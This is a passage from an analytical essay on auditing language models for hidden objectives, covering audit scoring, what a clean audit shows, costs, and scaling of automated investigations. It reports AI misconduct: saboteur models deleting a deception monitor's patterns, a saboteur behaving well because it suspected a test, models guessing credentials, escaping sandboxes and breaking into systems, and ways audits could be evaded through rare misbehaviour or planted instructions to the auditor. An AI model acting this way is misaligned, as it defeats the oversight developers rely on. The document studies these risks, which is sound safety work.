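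In the reward-model game, counting quirks measures a partly different achievement from naming the root cause, so it is not necessarily a fairer score. A pass-or-fail result jumps when the agent names the root cause, while the count may rise steadily. But the count can also jump if the agent finds the synthetic documents and copies their list of biases. In the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA helped the agent find the root cause, a benefit that the count alone would not have shown.

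Later work on language models suggests that better scoring removes some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a test that scored models by the probability they gave to the correct choice instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still began to improve only after a model's training loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, fell below a certain point. Zhao and colleagues also still saw their two groups of models when they measured errors on a continuous scale.

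*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one measure and rises smoothly on another. For audits, the answer in practice depends on how the results will be used. A developer who needs the root cause to repair a model gains little from an agent that nearly finds it, so the jump in wins is real for that purpose. Someone planning the next year's research would find the smooth measure more useful, because it shows that agents are getting closer.

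An experimenter could use the explore–trigger–recognize division to record both, noting whether the decisive evidence about the target appeared in a tool's output and whether the agent wrote down the right hypothesis, tested it, and included it in the final report. If wins suddenly increased, these records would show which part of the investigation had changed.

### From audit curves to research plans

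In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for investing more in methods that look inside models. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes his goal for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several.

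Amodei's goal is a threshold for usefulness, which is different from a sudden jump in success rates. If a developer will release a model only when its audits catch at least 90% of planted flaws, 85% isn't enough, even if the rate rises smoothly from 85% to 90%. Nanda's doubt is mostly about how good the tools can get. If the best possible version of a tool still misses too many deceptive models, it doesn't matter much whether success rises smoothly or in steps.

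Curves over parallel runs can't settle this disagreement, because they only show how often more attempts find what an agent can already find with a fixed set of tools. Research changes the chance of success in each attempt, possibly for only some targets.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the small model explored poorly before training. Six copies of the untrained explorer with a reviewer succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, almost the same as one trained explorer with the same reviewer.

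However, whether one trained explorer beat six untrained ones depended on the kind of virtual world. In worlds built with Unreal Engine 5, where glitches were farther from the starting point, the one trained explorer did better (36.9% versus 28.6%). In the smaller worlds built with Three.js, the six untrained explorers did better (47.1% versus 34.1%). No one could have predicted either result from a curve that varied only the number of trained explorers.

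Evidence about progress over months of research on alignment tools is mostly anecdotal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a design similar to the NLA in 2023. The NLA's auditing results appeared in May 2026, and another researcher, Chalnev, arrived at a closely related method at about the same time. The 2023 proposal would not have changed an auditing score, but the working tool would have clearly raised it.

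That looks like a step in calendar time, which doesn't measure effort. We can't tell from the record how many months people spent on the idea in between, or whether it became practical only once better models were available. The near-simultaneous discovery makes it plausible that better models were needed. If so, starting a large project in 2023 might not have brought the gain forward by much.

### An experiment that could settle the shape

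An experimenter could test whether success rises smoothly or in steps as one auditor gets more working time by using seven token limits, doubling from 3,125 to 200,000, with AuditBench's limit of 25,000 in the middle. The experimenter should tell the agent its limit and start every run from scratch, so that a lucky early discovery doesn't count at several limits.

The targets should be models the agent's developers have never seen. A reasonable set would have 60 models with planted quirks (15 for each of AuditBench's four training combinations) and 20 harmless models to check whether longer audits raise more false alarms. With 20 runs per model at each limit, this comes to 11,200 audits. That is slightly fewer than in AuditBench, but the agents could write a little over twice as many tokens in total because some runs would be much longer.

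Twenty runs are enough to recognize a large jump in success rate on a single target. An agent with a true success rate of 10% will succeed 5 or fewer times in about 99% of sets of 20 runs, while an agent with a rate of 50% will succeed between 6 and 14 times in about 96% of them. Detecting smaller differences would require combining evidence from many targets.

A grader who doesn't know the token limit should score the root cause, the number of correct and incorrect quirks, and the stages of the investigation. The experimenter should fix the grading rules before looking at any results, since changing them could change whether success appears to rise smoothly or in steps.

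For the analysis, let x be the number of times the token limit has doubled. The experimenter fits a flat line, a diminishing-returns curve in tokens, an S-curve in x and a step to half of the runs on each target, then checks which best predicts the other half. Including the flat line matters because some quirks may remain hidden at every limit. If a model predicts success rate Sᵢ at limit i, and the agent wins wᵢ of the nᵢ held-out runs there, its score is

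Σ [wᵢ log Sᵢ + (nᵢ − wᵢ) log(1 − Sᵢ)].

A higher score means better predictions. Testing on held-out runs prevents a curve with more adjustable numbers from winning merely by fitting noise.

Ordinary diminishing returns look S-shaped when plotted against doublings of effort, so an S-shape alone isn't evidence of a threshold. Steepness is a better guide. If an agent has a constant chance of success per token, its success rate takes about 4.5 doublings to rise from 10% to 90% of its maximum. On the fitted S-curve, the same rise takes about 4.4/b doublings. A rise over far fewer than 4.5 doublings would point to a threshold, and one over less than a single doubling would look like a step at this experiment's resolution. The experimenter could then test more limits within the steep part.

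The same design would work for tool research if a team saved a working copy of its tool every month and recorded the hours spent on it. Experimenters could later give each copy to the same auditor, run the auditor on the same unseen targets, and plot success against hours of development. They would need several such projects, because one tool's history might contain a lucky breakthrough.

The experimenters should publish a success curve for each target as well as the average, whichever kind of effort they vary. If success rates on individual targets jump at widely different levels of effort, the average can still rise smoothly. A developer with only one model to audit then can't tell from the average whether the next increase in effort will reveal anything.

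## Deciding when to stop and what a clean audit shows

A developer with one new model to audit gets either evidence of a hidden objective or a clean audit, meaning one that finds nothing. How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on how often such audits succeed. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

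π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π].

Suppose π is 20%, so that 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. An audit with the July 2025 super-agent's 42% success rate would find 84 of these and miss 116. The 800 harmless models also come out clean, so 116 of the 916 clean models, or about 13%, have a hidden objective. A single agent with a 13% success rate would miss 174, and the probability after a clean result would be about 18%, barely below the original 20%. An audit would have to find about 96% of hidden objectives to reduce the probability to 1%.

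A few false alarms barely change the probability that a model has a hidden objective after a clean audit, but they make a positive finding much less reliable. If the super-agent also flagged 5% of harmless models, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit would still be about 13%, but a flagged model would have one only 68% of the time.

The 20% is an assumption, and auditing games can't be used to estimate it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that developers should justify their assumptions about covert abilities more carefully, because a misaligned goal may need strong covert abilities to survive training. That would be a reason to choose a lower π for models that are bad at acting covertly. It would also make models with hidden goals the best able to evade an audit, which would lower d.

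### When another audit is worth its cost

Another audit is worth running if

p × r × V > C,

where p is the current probability of a hidden objective, r is the chance that the next audit finds it after the earlier ones missed it, V is the value of finding it, and C is the cost of the audit. Both p and r can fall as clean results accumulate, and r falls much faster if the auditors share a blind spot.

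Suppose 30% of hidden objectives are impossible for one kind of auditor to find, and each audit has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. A single audit still succeeds 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). The table starts from the same 20% prior.

| Clean audits in a row | Probability of a hidden objective, no blind spot | Probability with a 30% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
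| 3 | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 7.0% |

If the audits have no blind spot, a seventh audit after six clean ones is worthwhile when finding a hidden objective is worth more than about 250 times the cost of an audit. With a blind spot, finding one has to be worth about 2,500 times the cost, even though the model is more likely to have a hidden objective than it would be without the blind spot. In that case, the developer should stop running this kind of audit but not conclude that the model is safe.

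More audits of the same model can't show which column applies, because a harmless model and one with a well-hidden objective would both keep producing clean results. Using a second kind of auditor helps more. If it has its own 30% blind spot, independent of the first auditor's, three clean audits of each kind leave a 2.9% probability of a hidden objective, compared with 7.0% after six clean audits of one kind. Real auditors' blind spots probably overlap, so the benefit would be smaller.

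### The price of an audit and of checking its findings

Few researchers report what an audit costs. Egler and colleagues are an exception, reporting a cost of $1 for a basic audit in their fine-tuning study. Running a benchmark or summarizing all the training data makes an audit longer and more expensive.

Human review can cost more than the audits. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them malicious. At the study's 1% false positive rate, basic audits would cost about $1,000, catch two malicious jobs and flag about ten harmless ones. If reviewing each flagged job takes an hour and costs $100, the review would add about $1,200. A job that passed would still have a 0.8% chance of being malicious, down from 1%. The study's best set of tools would lower that to about 0.4%.

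These figures don't account for a malicious customer who retries or tries to mislead the auditor. If each attempt independently has a 56.2% chance of detection, the best rate in the study, a customer who submits four jobs from new accounts has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Egler and colleagues also warn that an attacker could add training examples that tell the auditor to ignore anything suspicious. Their own attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

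### A test with three overt saboteurs

Anthropic cites its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Treutlein and colleagues tested a light version of these audits in January 2026, in the sabotage game described earlier. The human auditor identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models.

All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed this model to sabotage Anthropic's work and collected its responses to real internal requests. They then removed the instructions and the private reasoning and trained the model on what was left. One saboteur learned to do as much damage as possible. The other two learned from subtler examples, one of them also from synthetic documents about a Claude that turns against Anthropic over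 safety violations. The two harmless models were the starting model and a copy of it trained on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude.

The agent worked through about 700 scenarios with the settings of a real pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who does the equivalent job in those audits, had a two-hour limit, or under four seconds per transcript, so Bowman relied on the agent's scores to choose what to read. A score for bizarre behavior was especially useful. In one incriminating transcript, the agent asked a saboteur to fix a crashing program that monitors other models for deception. The saboteur stopped the crashes by deleting all the patterns the program searched for.

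Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower a 20% prior probability of misalignment only to about 15%. The verdict on the harmless models was also fairly weak, partly because one had given a false report while acting as a monitor.

The most important limit is that the saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage. The auditing agent could read the models' private reasoning and write the start of their replies, and both methods produced open admissions of sabotage. These methods might fail on a more realistic saboteur. The sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it.

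All three saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. A model that only performed slightly below its ability would produce no transcript showing such behavior. To catch it, an auditor would have to compare its average performance with its ability, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively.

### From planted quirks to real flaws

The d in the formula should be the detection rate for real hidden objectives, but experimenters can measure it only on planted ones. Planted quirks may be easier to find than natural flaws. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can leave readable traces in a model's activations, and natural flaws may be more diffuse. If audits catch real hidden objectives half as often as planted ones, the super-agent's detection rate falls from 42% to 21%, and a clean audit lowers a 20% prior to about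 16%.

Some real flaws, however, are easier to find than planted ones because nobody trained the model to hide them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA, the tool that also helped find a planted objective, and its explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

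Other real flaws are common but appear only in situations auditors may not think to create. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a test in which a model using a computer reaches a login screen but has no password. All the Claude models tested tried to guess the credentials in every trial. Staff discovered the behavior while monitoring training, where some tasks had accidentally rewarded it. A review then found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged cheating or made it easy.

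Earlier checks missed these problems partly because they used older, weaker models to look for loopholes. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when given much more computation and better instructions. This is rare evidence from outside auditing games that extra effort helps, although Anthropic gives no success rates.

A target may also recognize that it is being audited. In one of the January transcripts, a saboteur refused an unauthorized request after reasoning that, if this was a test, refusing would earn it trust for later sabotage. The auditor could read that reasoning, but if the saboteur had kept it out of the text, the transcript would have looked like good behavior.

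Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. These signs appeared in the NLA explanations more often for evaluation transcripts than for real traffic, and less often when the researchers rewrote test inputs to be more realistic. Anthropic found a similar case in an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model behaved well over many simulated months of supporting a dependent user, but the NLA explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise. Good behavior in a test that the model suspects is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Suspicion can also cause many audit runs to miss the same problem, because a model that recognizes one simulated scenario will probably recognize many others.

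Researchers who use planted quirks can answer part of this criticism well. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviors may not represent real ones, but relies on them because it knows what the audit should find. Planted quirks are also useful as a minimum test. If the January audit had missed a model that sabotaged openly, Anthropic would have had little reason to trust it to catch a careful one. A developer choosing between two tools also needs only their ranking, not their exact success rates, to carry over to real flaws.

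Redwood Research argues that these games don't strongly support claims that an alignment assessment is reliable. That seems right, since planted quirks can provide much more convincing evidence that an audit is bad than that it is good.

### How many investigations Anthropic now runs

By September 2026, Anthropic was running about eight times as many automated investigations per model as in the July 2025 red-teaming test, and each could contain dozens of conversations. The figures for April 2026 come from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method.

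| Audit | Scenarios | Investigations per scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming test, July 2025 | 255 | 2 | 510 |
| Saboteur test, January 2026 | About 700 | About 3 | About 2,100 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 1,150 | 2 | 2,300 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | About 2,100 | About 2 | About 4,100 |

Almost all the growth came from new scenarios rather than more repeats. This makes sense if the main danger is a quirk that no existing scenario would bring out. Anthropic still lists gaps, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that a model can't complete without leaving its sandbox, the isolated computer it is supposed to stay in.

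Human reviewers have to cover much more material than before. A separate model scores every investigation on several dozen kinds of behavior. Across the whole alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, experts spent many person-days and read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

If 4,100 independent investigations all fail to show a behavior, its true rate in those scenarios is probably below 0.09%. A behavior that appears in one investigation in 10,000 would have only a 34% chance of appearing even once in 4,100. Anthropic says no feasible number of investigations could characterize some behaviors this rare, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

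A model might deliberately misbehave so rarely that an audit is unlikely to catch it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could do this by telling it to perform a harmless action 1% of the time. The model sometimes did so when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one. In three other versions of the test, it never performed the action in 4,000 samples. The models tested so far don't seem able to carry out this strategy unaided.

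A clean audit therefore gives more reassurance about some kinds of harm than others. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable execution without detection, but less about one-off actions. For example, a model that misbehaves at one opportunity in 5,000 has about a 44% chance of completing 4,100 investigations, with one opportunity each, without misbehaving. With millions of users, it could then commit single harmful acts every day, though it would almost never complete a plan that needed ten such acts in a row.

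Anthropic has become somewhat more cautious in its conclusions. Redwood Research notes that the company was "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's internal evaluations had missed these break-ins, which outside evaluators caught. Another outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials, then found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same.

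The next release, Mythos 5.2, kept the "low" rating in November 2026. Anthropic argues for each new model's rating by listing changes from the previous model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the rating but worries that this format could let Anthropic rely on an old argument for too long, because each change looks small by itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The January test measured detection on variants of Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't give d for a model that is better at noticing tests. Anthropic could measure d again by training new saboteurs from Mythos 5.2, this time with concealment, and auditing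 them blind.
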